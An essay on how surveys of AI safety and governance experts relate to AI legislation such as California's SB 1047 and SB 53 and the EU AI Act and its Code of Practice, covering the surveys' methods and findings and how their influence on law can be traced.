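# How Surveys of AI Safety and Governance Experts Are Cited in AI Legislation and Regulation

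## Expert surveys, the laws they bear on, and what counts as citing them

Since 2023, researchers have surveyed specialists in AI safety and governance about what the companies that build the most capable AI models should do, and have published the results as percentages. Over the same period, governments in Europe and the United States have been writing rules for those companies, and supporters of the rules have often appealed to expert opinion. In February 2024, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener announced SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large AI models, in the press release *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. The release cited "one recent survey", without naming it, in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority in AI research and 73% felt "substantial" or "extreme" concern that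 AI would fall into the hands of dangerous groups.

A legislator reading that paragraph could not tell who had answered the survey, how the questions were worded, or how many people had ignored the invitation. No one could tell whether the survey had shaped the bill or whether a staff member had looked for a supporting figure after the bill already existed. Arguments about experts and AI law tend to confuse the kind of evidence cited with the kind of connection it has to the law.

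### Kinds of evidence about expert opinion

A specialist survey questions people chosen for their work on AI safety, AI governance or a related field of risk. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports one run from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.) The researchers invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 answered. They chose the invitees by judgement, treating publications and jobs as signs of expertise and considering who was likely to be available and willing. They concede that their list probably leaned towards people they already knew.

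A survey like this can show what a group of well-informed people thinks about fairly technical proposals, some of which a wider sample would not have heard of. It shows the opinion of the whole field only if the list of invitees covers the field, and AI safety and governance has no membership roll to check the list against.

A researcher survey goes to machine learning or AI researchers in general, usually a sample of people who have published papers in the field. The organisers draw invitees from a list (the sampling frame) that does not depend on personal contacts, so the results can more plausibly be taken to represent the profession. But most of the respondents do not work on risk or regulation. Someone who trains image classifiers may have no settled view on what an outside audit of a language model should contain. A low response rate can also make the results much less representative,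 since people who care about the subject may be more likely to reply. The phrase "AI researchers" in the SB 1047 release suggests a survey of this kind.

Open letters differ from surveys because nobody records the people who declined to sign. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and tens of thousands of people signed it. A letter shows that particular people, often well-known ones, endorsed an exact text. In one respect this is better than a survey, since the signatories are identifiable and have staked some reputation on the claim. But without a count of those who declined, even thirty thousand signatures are compatible with almost any level of support in the field.

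When a public body holds a consultation, it asks for comments, and interested parties choose whether to reply. Companies, trade associations and campaign groups do so because they have something at stake and staff to do the writing. Consultations are good at turning up objections and practical details that drafters missed, but the number of submissions for and against is very weak evidence of the balance of expert opinion.

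A public poll samples voters or residents. It may matter more to a politician than any of the others, and it can show that a law would be popular, but it doesn't show what experts believe.

These are easy to tell apart on paper, but the distinctions quickly blur in political use. A speaker or press officer has room for one sentence and shortens the description of the respondents to "experts" or "researchers", which makes 70% of a specialist survey look identical to 70% of a researcher survey. The field is also small, so the same people are asked for their views repeatedly, and their answers look like independent confirmation. *New Survey*, in which Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues summarize their results, lists Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, among the respondents. Russell had also signed the pause letter, so an advocate who cites the letter and the survey as two bodies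 of opinion has counted him twice.

### Four degrees of connection between a survey and a law

Statutes rarely carry footnotes, so when an official text cites a survey, it is usually a document about the law, such as a press release, a policy paper, or a committee analysis (the report that legislative staff write on a bill before its hearing). A survey and a legal text can be connected in four ways, and each supports a different claim.

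A named citation lets a reader look up the survey. It also proves that someone responsible for the document knew of the survey and thought it worth mentioning. Research on other policy fields gives good reason not to treat a citation as proof of influence. Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018), in *Does citation matter?*, collected 86 policy documents on childhood obesity from the Australian state of New South Wales. Just under half cited any research on obesity, and fewer than a third cited peer-reviewed research. Officials mostly cited studies to support an argument or a chosen solution, and the researchers often could not tell whether a cited study had affected the policy. They concluded that a citation shows the research was accessible and relevant.

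The lack of a citation also does not show that officials ignored the research. Newson and colleagues found places where officials had clearly considered research without citing it directly. *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use*, a study of software that counts citations in policy documents, has the same limitation because the method depends on policymakers citing the research that informed them, which they do not always do.

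In an unnamed citation, such as the one in the SB 1047 release, the writer reports findings without naming their source. This shows that the writer had the figures, perhaps from the survey itself, a briefing or a news story. Sometimes a reader can identify the source by matching the numbers to a published table. Until someone does, nobody can check the question wording or the response rate, which determine what the numbers mean.

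The third connection is a person who designs or answers a survey and also drafts a law, advises a legislator or sits on an official panel. This overlap proves only that the results could have reached policymakers, not that they did, and it is close to inevitable in this field. Schuett and colleagues believe their 92 invitees included a large share of the leading experts in a relatively small field, so a government looking for advice on AI safety would probably hire some of them even if no official had read the paper. Outsiders also cannot learn what a particular adviser said in the survey, because the answers are anonymous and only 33 of the 51 respondents agreed to be named. In any case, the survey probably just recorded an opinion the adviser already held.

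The last of the four kinds of evidence is matching content, where a law requires what survey respondents favoured but no document or person links the two. It is the weakest of the four, though striking matches make it tempting to rely on. For example, respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues almost unanimously supported outside testing of models before release. The researchers had taken their 50 statements from what AI companies already did, what the companies had said they would do, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. Before the survey went out in April 2023, OpenAI had already commissioned an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, to test GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour, and had announced plans for third-party audits. The drafter of a later law requiring outside testing could have found the idea in any of those places.

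Schuett and colleagues offer a simple model of how such practices become law. Companies experiment with different mechanisms, best practices emerge and inform technical standards, and legislators write the standards into law. The authors note that these steps often happen in parallel. They meant their survey mainly to help best practices emerge, and hoped it might also inform standards and laws. If the model is roughly right, the survey and the statute both draw on the same company experiments. They would resemble each other even if no drafter had read the survey, so the resemblance cannot show whether any drafter relied on it.

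Political scientists who study lobbying face the same problem. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) describes a method that compares what a group wanted with what the law contained, and points out that public opinion or other groups' efforts can produce the same match. The main alternative is process-tracing, which follows the causal chain from what the group wanted and how it tried to get it, through whether it had access to the people deciding and how they responded, to the outcome. For a survey, useful evidence would be a drafting memo that discusses the results, an amendment whose wording changed after the results were published, or a provision that copies an unusual phrase first used in the questionnaire.

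Process-tracing is also difficult because lobbyists and officials both have reasons to misreport who influenced whom, and much of the relevant discussion happens in private. Dür warns against treating a gap in the documents as proof that nothing happened. So when a law merely matches a survey, it is usually right to conclude that influence is unproven rather than absent.

### Deciding, rethinking and justifying

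Suppose a drafter did read the survey and cite it by name. It remains open what the survey did for the drafter. Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use social research, drew distinctions in the 1970s that the field still relies on. In the version that the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets out, officials may apply research directly to a decision, they may absorb it in a way that changes how they think about a problem, or they may call on it tactically to support or attack a proposal. (Weiss adds a further category, for cases where a rule obliges officials to use research.)

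Three invented examples show the difference.

- Deciding: a committee has the votes for one new duty on AI companies and is torn between outside audits and advance notice to rival companies. Its staff look up a specialist survey, see that respondents favour audits by a wide margin, and draft the audit clause.
- Changing how a problem looks: a legislator thinks of AI law as a matter of biased hiring software. Over a year she keeps meeting reports of surveys in which experts worry about models that could help someone build a weapon. She starts asking about that in hearings, and no bill of hers ever mentions a survey.
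- Justifying: a senator has already written an audit bill. The day before the announcement an aide searches for a number to put in the press release and finds one.

If the survey had found the opposite, the committee would have written a different clause, but the senator's aide in the last case would have looked for a different survey.

In *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (2008), the political scientist Christina Boswell studied how the European Commission used research on immigration, and distinguished two ways that knowledge can serve as justification. It can substantiate, by lending authority to a particular policy position, or legitimise, by making an organisation look as if it deserves to be in charge because it listens to experts. Her scheme does not fully match Weiss's. *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, also by Boswell, counts a slow change of outlook as instrumental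 use, along with direct use in a decision, since in both cases the research alters policy. For the study of surveys, it seems better to keep the two kinds of use separate, because a change of outlook leaves much less evidence in the documents.

Boswell also offers signs for telling the uses apart, of which publicity is the most useful here. An organisation that uses research to get a decision right has little reason to advertise it. One that wants legitimacy will advertise its use of research widely, and one that wants support for a position will publicise the findings that help. This suggests that the visible record of how surveys are used in AI laws is lopsided. A search for citations will find many that serve as justification, because those appear in press releases and speeches, but it may find no trace of a committee that changed its mind because of survey results.

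Using research to justify a position can still be worthwhile. The National Research Council observes that when policymakers argue from evidence, their opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence or leave it unchallenged. According to AcaWiki's summary, Weiss's 1979 article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* makes the related point that research is more likely to make a difference when partisans are ready to fight for it. A senator's 70% figure, cited without a named source, can at least prompt someone to ask where it came from.

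The categories are rough. Officials may not be able to say whether a finding persuaded them or they simply liked it, and the National Research Council reports that scholars who have tried to sort real cases into such categories found the boundaries blurred. Documents can show that someone cited a survey, and occasionally that a text changed afterwards, but they seldom show why.

### The laws and policy papers

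All the texts below are at least partly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Each text defines the term in its own way or uses a different one.

- EU AI Act: the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.
- Code of Practice, which sets out how providers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the AI Act: the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.
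- California SB 1047: Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.
- California SB 53, Wiener's later bill on frontier AI: Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.
- New York's RAISE Act: the legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December.
- Illinois SB 315: a frontier AI bill from the 2025–2026 legislative session.
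- UK papers of October 2023: the government published them in the days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which opened on 1 November.

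## What the surveys asked and found

Researchers published four main surveys of AI specialists between May 2023 and June 2026, and their dates limit what each could have affected. The Centre for the Governance of AI released its results in May 2023, while EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act and nine months before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047. A team led from the Future of Life Institute published the next survey in November 2024. By then the Act was in force and Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, but drafters were still working on the Code of Practice. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) helped run the third survey. The organisers collected answers in the autumn before the final Code came out and published the results the month after it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published its survey in June 2026, half a year after New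 York's governor signed the RAISE Act.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed machine learning researchers since 2016. Most of its questions are about what AI will do, and far fewer are about what companies or governments should do.

### What developers should do

Schuett and colleagues all worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI when they ran the 2023 survey, and their acknowledgements name no funder. To choose whom to invite, they picked sectors (AI companies, universities, civil society, and a remainder that included government), then organisations in each sector, then people in each organisation, and finally added some individuals from elsewhere. The survey was open from 26 April to 8 May 2023. Partway through, the team held an online workshop for the invitees and reminded attendees to fill in the questionnaire. Of those invited, 55% completed it.

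The 50 statements were about what "AGI labs" should do. The researchers used this term for companies that aim to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and also counted Microsoft and Meta. One statement reads, "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." A third-party audit is done by an organisation independent of the developer. Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or said they didn't know. They could skip 20 of the statements. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes.

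The agreement rate, meaning the share of respondents who somewhat or strongly agreed, reached 98% for seven statements. The abstract lists five of them:

- assessing risks before releasing a model
- testing models for dangerous capabilities
- third-party audits
- safety restrictions on how people can use a model
- red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses

The other two were monitoring systems after release and checking research for possible harms before publishing it. With 51 respondents, 98% means that all but one agreed. The remaining person disagreed in the case of audits and red teaming, but nobody disagreed with risk assessments, capability tests or restrictions on use. In the paper, 98% is also the share of statements that a majority of respondents agreed with (49 of 50). The average agreement rate across all the statements was 85%.

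The one statement without a majority was that labs should notify each other before deploying powerful models. About 42% agreed, and slightly more took no side. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the lowest averages were:

- notify other labs before deployment: 0.4
- do not deploy models much more capable than any existing model: 0.6
- let researchers from other labs scrutinise powerful models before deployment: 0.7
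- notify people whom a model will harm: 0.9
- notify the appropriate government body before deployment: 0.9

Few people actively opposed even these. The highest disagreement on any statement was 16%, for the one about jumps in capability.

Two of the practices with below-average support are directly relevant to legislation. Telling a government body before a release received an average score of 0.9, and registering large training runs with one received 1.1, compared with 1.39 for the whole list. Respondents still leaned towards both ideas. They supported reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other labs much more strongly, at 1.7, so the survey doesn't show a general aversion to government. Schuett and colleagues speculate that registering training runs scored lower because respondents were unsure which public body would be the right one.

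Lab staff agreed with the statements more than any other group. The 25 respondents from AI companies averaged 1.54 across all statements, compared with 1.36 for the 13 from civil society and 1.16 for the 13 academics. Advocates of regulation might find this the paper's most useful result, since it suggests that the people a law would regulate do not object to its contents. But lab staff agreed less than academics on notifying a government before deployment (0.5 compared with 1.5), and less than everyone else on pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities (1.4 compared with 1.9). The differences on single statements were not statistically significant, and with groups this small they could easily be due to chance. It is also unclear how many companies the 25 came from. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, eleven gave Google DeepMind as their employer,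 one gave Anthropic and none gave OpenAI.

The researchers wrote that US regulators and legislators could use the findings to prioritize interventions, that the findings could inform the EU debate about general-purpose AI, and that the UK government could use them in drafting its planned rules. They also suggested specific provisions, including mandatory audits before deployment and tests for dangerous capabilities. Article 9 of the EU's draft AI Act, on risk management, did not explicitly mention internal audit teams, chief risk officers or board risk committees, and the researchers argued that their results highlighted the importance of all three. In a blog post the following month, Schuett and colleagues announced "broad expert consensus" in the headline and described support for the leading practices as "overwhelming".

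### Which measures would reduce harm

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked whether particular measures would work, and against which dangers, because a respondent can agree that companies should do something without expecting it to achieve much. Three of the six researchers worked at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter. Noemi Dreksler of the Centre for the Governance of AI had also co-written the 2023 survey. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford became involved in the EU Code of Practice, and the team states in a footnote that the survey began earlier and is unconnected to that work.

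The team collected candidate measures from the literature, including the list in the 2023 survey. Fifteen people at a conference in California rated 37 of them, and the team then narrowed these to 27. For the main survey, it approached 303 people in five fields: AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It found them through Google Scholar, papers it considered influential, recommendations and professional contacts. Seventy-six people (25%) answered. Eight in ten respondents worked at universities or non-profits. Only six respondents (8%) worked in industry, compared with 17% of the people approached.

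Respondents rated every measure four times, once for each of four risks that the team had drawn from the AI Act:

- disruption of critical sectors, for example through cyberattacks
- damage to democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and other serious threats to public health and safety
- harmful bias and discrimination

Each time, respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the measure would effectively reduce the risk. There was no separate scale for feasibility, but respondents could choose "Not feasible" instead of a rating if they thought that science or engineering did not yet allow a robust version of the measure. Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91% of respondents thought each measure technically feasible, a figure that seems to count everyone who did not choose that option. This is a weak test of feasibility, and it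 does not consider cost.

The instructions also told respondents to assume that the law already required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. This kept worries about bad enforcement out of the ratings. Respondents therefore judged how well a working legal duty would reduce a risk, but did not say whether a legislature should impose it.

Finally, each respondent picked the ten measures they thought would work best in combination. Three measures did well in both exercises. Across risk areas, agreement rates ranged from 70% to 91% for sharing incident reports and security information, from 70% to 86% for risk assessments before deployment, and from 62% to 87% for third-party audits before deployment. Almost two-thirds of respondents put audits in their top ten, and more than 40% included each of the other two measures.

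The written comments, about 120 pages of them, give some idea why. (The team used an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to help find patterns in them, and then had people review the summaries.)

- Incident reporting: many respondents pointed to aviation, where similar systems have worked, and several wanted companies to report near misses as well as actual harm. One warned that regulators could drown in information.
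- Third-party audits: respondents valued an outside view and often wanted red teaming included. They worried that auditors had no standard methods and might lack expertise or independence.
- Risk assessments before deployment: many regarded these as good practice for any risk, especially with specialists in the relevant danger taking part. Several doubted that a company eager to release a model would assess it honestly.

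The ranking also partly reflects the team's requirement that a top measure have support in all four risk areas. Audits, assessments and incident reports are ways to find out about a problem, and they can be as useful for a biased model as for one that helps design a pathogen. Filtering a model's inputs and outputs ranked lower because its agreement rate was 84% in one area but only 51% in another. A legislator worried mainly about biological weapons would find the ratings for that risk more useful than the overall top three.

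The 2024 results partly overlap with those from 2023, when audits and risk assessments also came near the top and incident reporting ranked tenth by average score. The match is less impressive than it would be if two teams had worked independently, because the 2024 list borrowed from the earlier one and one researcher worked on both surveys.

Uuk and colleagues made a stronger policy claim than their predecessors, writing that the results suggest effective regulation should mandate strong reporting mechanisms, independent oversight and several layers of mitigation. They also argued that research on effective measures should inform the codes of practice that the AI Act called for by May 2025.

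### Thresholds, and the split over training compute

A law on frontier AI also has to specify which models it covers and at what point a developer must do more or stop. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements on these questions to a larger group of specialists. Jonas Schuett, who also led the 2023 survey, led a team from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and OECD.AI, the OECD's programme on AI policy.

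The team invited 268 members of OECD.AI's own network of advisers, which includes people from government and business, and 111 AI researchers at leading institutions. Of these 379 people, 166 (44%) took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024, after the organisers had extended the deadline three times. All questions were optional, and many people dropped out before the end. Around 160 rated the first group of statements and around 113 rated the last. A public consultation ran alongside the survey for people who had not been invited.

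The researchers defined a threshold as a predefined point above which additional safeguards are necessary. A training compute threshold depends on how much computation training the model took. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate. A red line marks an ability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards. A risk threshold depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be.

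Participants agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that a company should disclose publicly when a model crosses one. They did not agree on the main question for lawmakers, which is what else the company should do at that point.

Experts were also divided over using training compute to gauge risk. Supporters pointed out that compute is easy to measure and that outsiders can verify it. Critics replied that developers can game a compute threshold and that it can quickly become ineffective. But experts widely agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide that a system poses an unacceptable risk, because it is an imperfect proxy for danger.

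The disagreement is awkward for legislators because the EU had already put a compute threshold into law. Under the AI Act, as Uuk and colleagues describe it, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The specialists' answers do not show that they oppose this threshold, since someone could support using compute to select models for extra duties, as the Act does, while rejecting it as the final test of danger. But a supporter of the Act could not cite this survey as evidence that specialists endorse its threshold.

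The specialists in the 2025 survey split, while those in the 2023 survey had agreed on almost everything. This may be because the 2025 sample was larger and included many more people from outside the AI safety field, or because the questions forced choices between concrete options. My best guess is both, but the two surveys differ in too many ways to tell.

In 2025, Schuett and colleagues were more restrained about policy, calling their results a snapshot that can serve as evidence in policy discussions and saying that more research is needed. Some participants doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool. The researchers did not ask about this directly, and they concede that the questionnaire may have suggested that thresholds are desirable.

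### How likely a catastrophe is

Other surveys deal with the size of the danger, which matters to the case for a law but gives a drafter little to put in it. One of these is the newest specialist survey, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which 272 specialists judged 24 types of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. They came from 37 countries and answered in three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The organisers used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasoning and then revise their answers.

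For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in financial damage without any deaths. Assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards, most of the estimates fell below 10%. The five exceptions included dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, which the survey counted as one risk. The panel agreed much less about priorities. IDM reports that when participants named their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%.

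The MIT AI Risk Initiative argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most established risk management frameworks and would require action. It concludes that voluntary efforts by developers are not enough and that AI needs enforceable rules. The panel assigned primary responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but the argument for binding rules is the organisers' own.

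The surveys by AI Impacts go to a much wider group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 round. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on AI risk, paid for it. The sampling frame was everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading AI journal. The team found 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. It kept the invitations vague to avoid attracting people with strong views on the subject, and it offered $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate.

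Only about 10% of the respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. The survey asked respondents to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The median respondent gave 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example. The mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. Other questions asked directly about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

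Most of these researchers (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. When asked which pace of progress over five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose something slower than the current speed and 39% chose something faster. The 70% and 73% in Senator Wiener's press release match two other results of this survey.

AI Impacts published a newer round in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. The organisers invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article. The median answer to the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% the year before.

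The median answer doubled from 5% to 10%, but the shift in opinion may be quite small. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median moves from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 47% did so on this question. In the newer round, according to Portfolio, 51% did, across three versions of the question combined.

Other groups have given lower estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI experts put the median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while people with strong forecasting records put it at 0.38%. That question was narrower because it left out disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, asked experts, forecasters and the public about an AI disaster again in late spring 2026, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report on a Bloomberg article.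 The institute asks for specific predictions and later checks their accuracy, which is not possible with opinions such as the view that labs should commission audits.

### The surveys side by side

| Survey | Run by | People asked | Answered | Format | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, May 2023 | Centre for the Governance of AI | AI safety and governance specialists | 51 of 92 | Agreement with 50 statements on what labs should do | 98% agreement on seven practices |
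| Uuk and colleagues, November 2024 | Future of Life Institute, with academic partners and the Centre for the Governance of AI | Specialists in AI safety and four other risk fields | 76 of 303 | Effectiveness of 27 measures against four risks; choice of ten | Incident reporting, audits and risk assessments on top |
| Schuett and colleagues, August 2025 | Centre for the Governance of AI, OECD.AI and Oxford | OECD.AI advisers and AI researchers | 166 of 379 | Agreement with 98 statements on thresholds | Support for several types of threshold; split over training compute |
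| MIT AI Risk Initiative, June 2026 | MIT | Specialists in AI risk and governance | 272 | Delphi ratings of 24 risks | 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
| Grace and colleagues, answers from October 2023 | AI Impacts | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 of 18,459 | Forecasts and opinions | Median 5% for extremely bad outcomes |
| Newer AI Impacts round, answers from December 2024, as reported by Portfolio | AI Impacts | Authors at six AI venues | 2,052 of 19,874 (1,580 analysed) | Forecasts and opinions | Median 10% for extinction or severe disempowerment |

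## The EU AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act cites no survey of AI specialists or researchers. Its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain the legislators' reasons, refer to treaties, earlier laws and a set of ethics guidelines from a Commission expert group. The Code of Practice does not cite an expert survey either, but it is more plausible that one influenced it. Its drafters had more freedom to choose what to require, they were still working when Uuk and colleagues published their survey, and one of them had co-written the 2023 survey.

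### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended use. Software that screens job applicants, for example, would have faced stricter rules than a spam filter. The proposal had no specific rules for models without a single intended use, such as one that can write code, answer medical questions and draft adverts. National governments added such rules to the negotiating position they agreed in December 2022, about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

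The European Parliament went further. Its position of May 2023 added Article 28b, which put duties on the providers of "foundation models", the companies that develop these models and put them on the market. ORCG's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a policy paper from a research group on global catastrophic risks, describes the article as paradigm-shifting but criticises its requirements as vague and too weak for the most capable models. Others found parts of the article too burdensome for small companies. ORCG thought a tiered system could meet both complaints by placing extra requirements, such as mandatory third-party evaluations and red teaming, on a small group of highly capable models.

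The 2023 survey came too late to shape Article 28b. Respondents could fill in the questionnaire until 8 May, and Parliament's committees voted on the text on 11 May, after months of drafting. The survey could still have affected the talks between Parliament and national governments, which ended with a deal that December. The outcome gives little sign of it. The Act does have two tiers, and Article 55, which the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reprints, gives providers of models with systemic risk four extra duties:

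- evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks

Nothing in this list requires a company to let outsiders examine its model. Recital 114 mentions independent external testing, but only as an alternative to internal testing. Third-party audits had 98% support in the survey, so negotiators working from its results would have had a strong reason to require them.

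In April 2023, twelve members of Parliament who were working on the Act did respond to another kind of expert statement, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. In a public letter, they said they considered some of its warnings alarmist but agreed with its main message, and they called for an international summit on AI.

Survey figures are more likely to appear in lobbying papers than in the Act itself, because percentages are more useful to campaign groups and trade associations than to legal drafters. But a citation in a lobbying paper would not show that the survey affected the Act.

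### Who drafted the Code

Article 55 is brief, and its requirement to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" could mean a two-page memo or a year of testing. The Act leaves the detail to codes of practice. The Code gives companies a route to compliance that the regulator has helped to design. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act.

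The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed thirteen outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it chose them for expertise, experience and independence (which included having no financial interests), and for a balance of gender and geography. The groups divided the work as follows:

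- Working Group 1: transparency and copyright
- Working Group 2: assessing systemic risk, chaired by Matthias Samwald
- Working Group 3: technical measures against systemic risk, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio
- Working Group 4: governance measures against systemic risk, chaired by Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament

Work on the Code of Practice began in October 2024, and drafts were published in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025). The safety and security chapter of the final text of July 2025 sets out the rules for models with systemic risk (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The nine chairs and vice-chairs of groups 2, 3 and 4 wrote this chapter.

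A consultation for the Code of Practice that closed in September 2024 received 427 submissions. The first draft drew 354 responses and the second drew 336, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs also held workshops with providers and met representatives of national governments and the European Parliament.

Both later drafts call the collection of these responses a "multi-stakeholder survey" or "the EU survey", so a search of the Code's history for "survey" will find it. The名 "EU survey" probably comes from EUSurvey, the Commission's software for online questionnaires. It was a consultation open to participants and observers in the Code's plenary, a body of several hundred people from industry, universities and civil society, so the responses don't add to the specialist surveys' evidence of agreement.

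At the end of the first draft, the drafters also list their sources: existing best practices, the consultation, a workshop with providers, several international agreements and, "most importantly", the Act itself. The agreements include the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in 2024. The list includes no expert survey. In the later drafts, the chairs add that the "evolving literature on AI governance" continues to inform them. That literature includes the specialist surveys, but the phrase is too general to count even as an unnamed citation because it reports no finding.

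The drafters were willing to name research. For protection against theft, Samwald and colleagues refer companies to a report by RAND, an American research institute, on securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). That report describes security measures that an engineer can implement. A survey result such as "87% of experts think audits would reduce this risk" would not have helped a company comply, so we can infer little from its absence from the Code about whether the drafters knew of it.

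### Three measures through the drafts

Every draft of the Code includes counterparts to the three measures that ranked highest in the survey by Uuk and colleagues.

| Measure favoured in the survey | First draft, November 2024 | Second and third drafts, December 2024 and March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before deployment | "Sufficient" independent expert testing before deployment; experts may also review the company's evidence and its safety framework | Second draft: a separate commitment on external risk assessment | Independent evaluators test the model, with two exemptions | Clearer duty, but narrower and with exemptions |
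| Risk assessments before deployment | Assessment from before training until after release; report to the AI Office ahead of the release decision | Third draft: assessment throughout the model's life, "in particular" before release | Full assessment before release; report due by the time of release, sometimes up to 15 business days later | Assessment kept; regulator may see it later |
| Sharing incident reports and security information | Processes to report serious incidents and near misses to the AI Office | Second draft: a separate commitment on reporting serious incidents | First report on a serious incident due within 2 to 15 days; near misses matter mainly as background | Deadlines added; near misses cut back |

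The rule on outside testing changed the most. In the first draft it was broad but weak. Companies were to enable independent assessment "as appropriate", and the drafters asked when it might be unnecessary and who would count as a suitable evaluator. Samwald and colleagues answer some of these questions in the final text. An evaluator must be independent of the company in finances, operations and management, know the risk in question and have experience testing models. The company must provide adequate access, information and time. Samwald and colleagues regard at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

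A company can avoid outside testing in two cases. The first is when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that went through the process or was on the market before the Code appeared. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks. A company releasing its most capable model yet will rarely meet this condition, so the exemption should mostly help with minor or smaller models. The second case worries me more, and should worry any regulator. It applies when a company has searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none.

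The company must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it can still release the model. Few organisations are qualified to do this work, so companies may often have reason to use the exemption.

The duty also became narrower. In the first draft, the drafters suggested that independent experts might review a company's safety framework and reports as well as its model. The final text requires companies to have outsiders test the model, but calls for outside checks on their risk management only "as appropriate". Respondents who favoured audits because they wanted an outside view of the whole company got less than they asked for. The drafters also moved external assessment from a separate commitment into an appendix on model evaluations.

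The final text keeps the main demand on risk assessment, that a company complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market and proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. The company writes its own criteria for "acceptable", subject to conditions in the Code, so the Code only partly addresses the concern of respondents who doubted that a company eager to release a model would assess it honestly. The first draft had companies send their reports to the AI Office before deciding to release. Under the final text, the report can arrive on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office has received an interim report and believes the company is acting in good faith.

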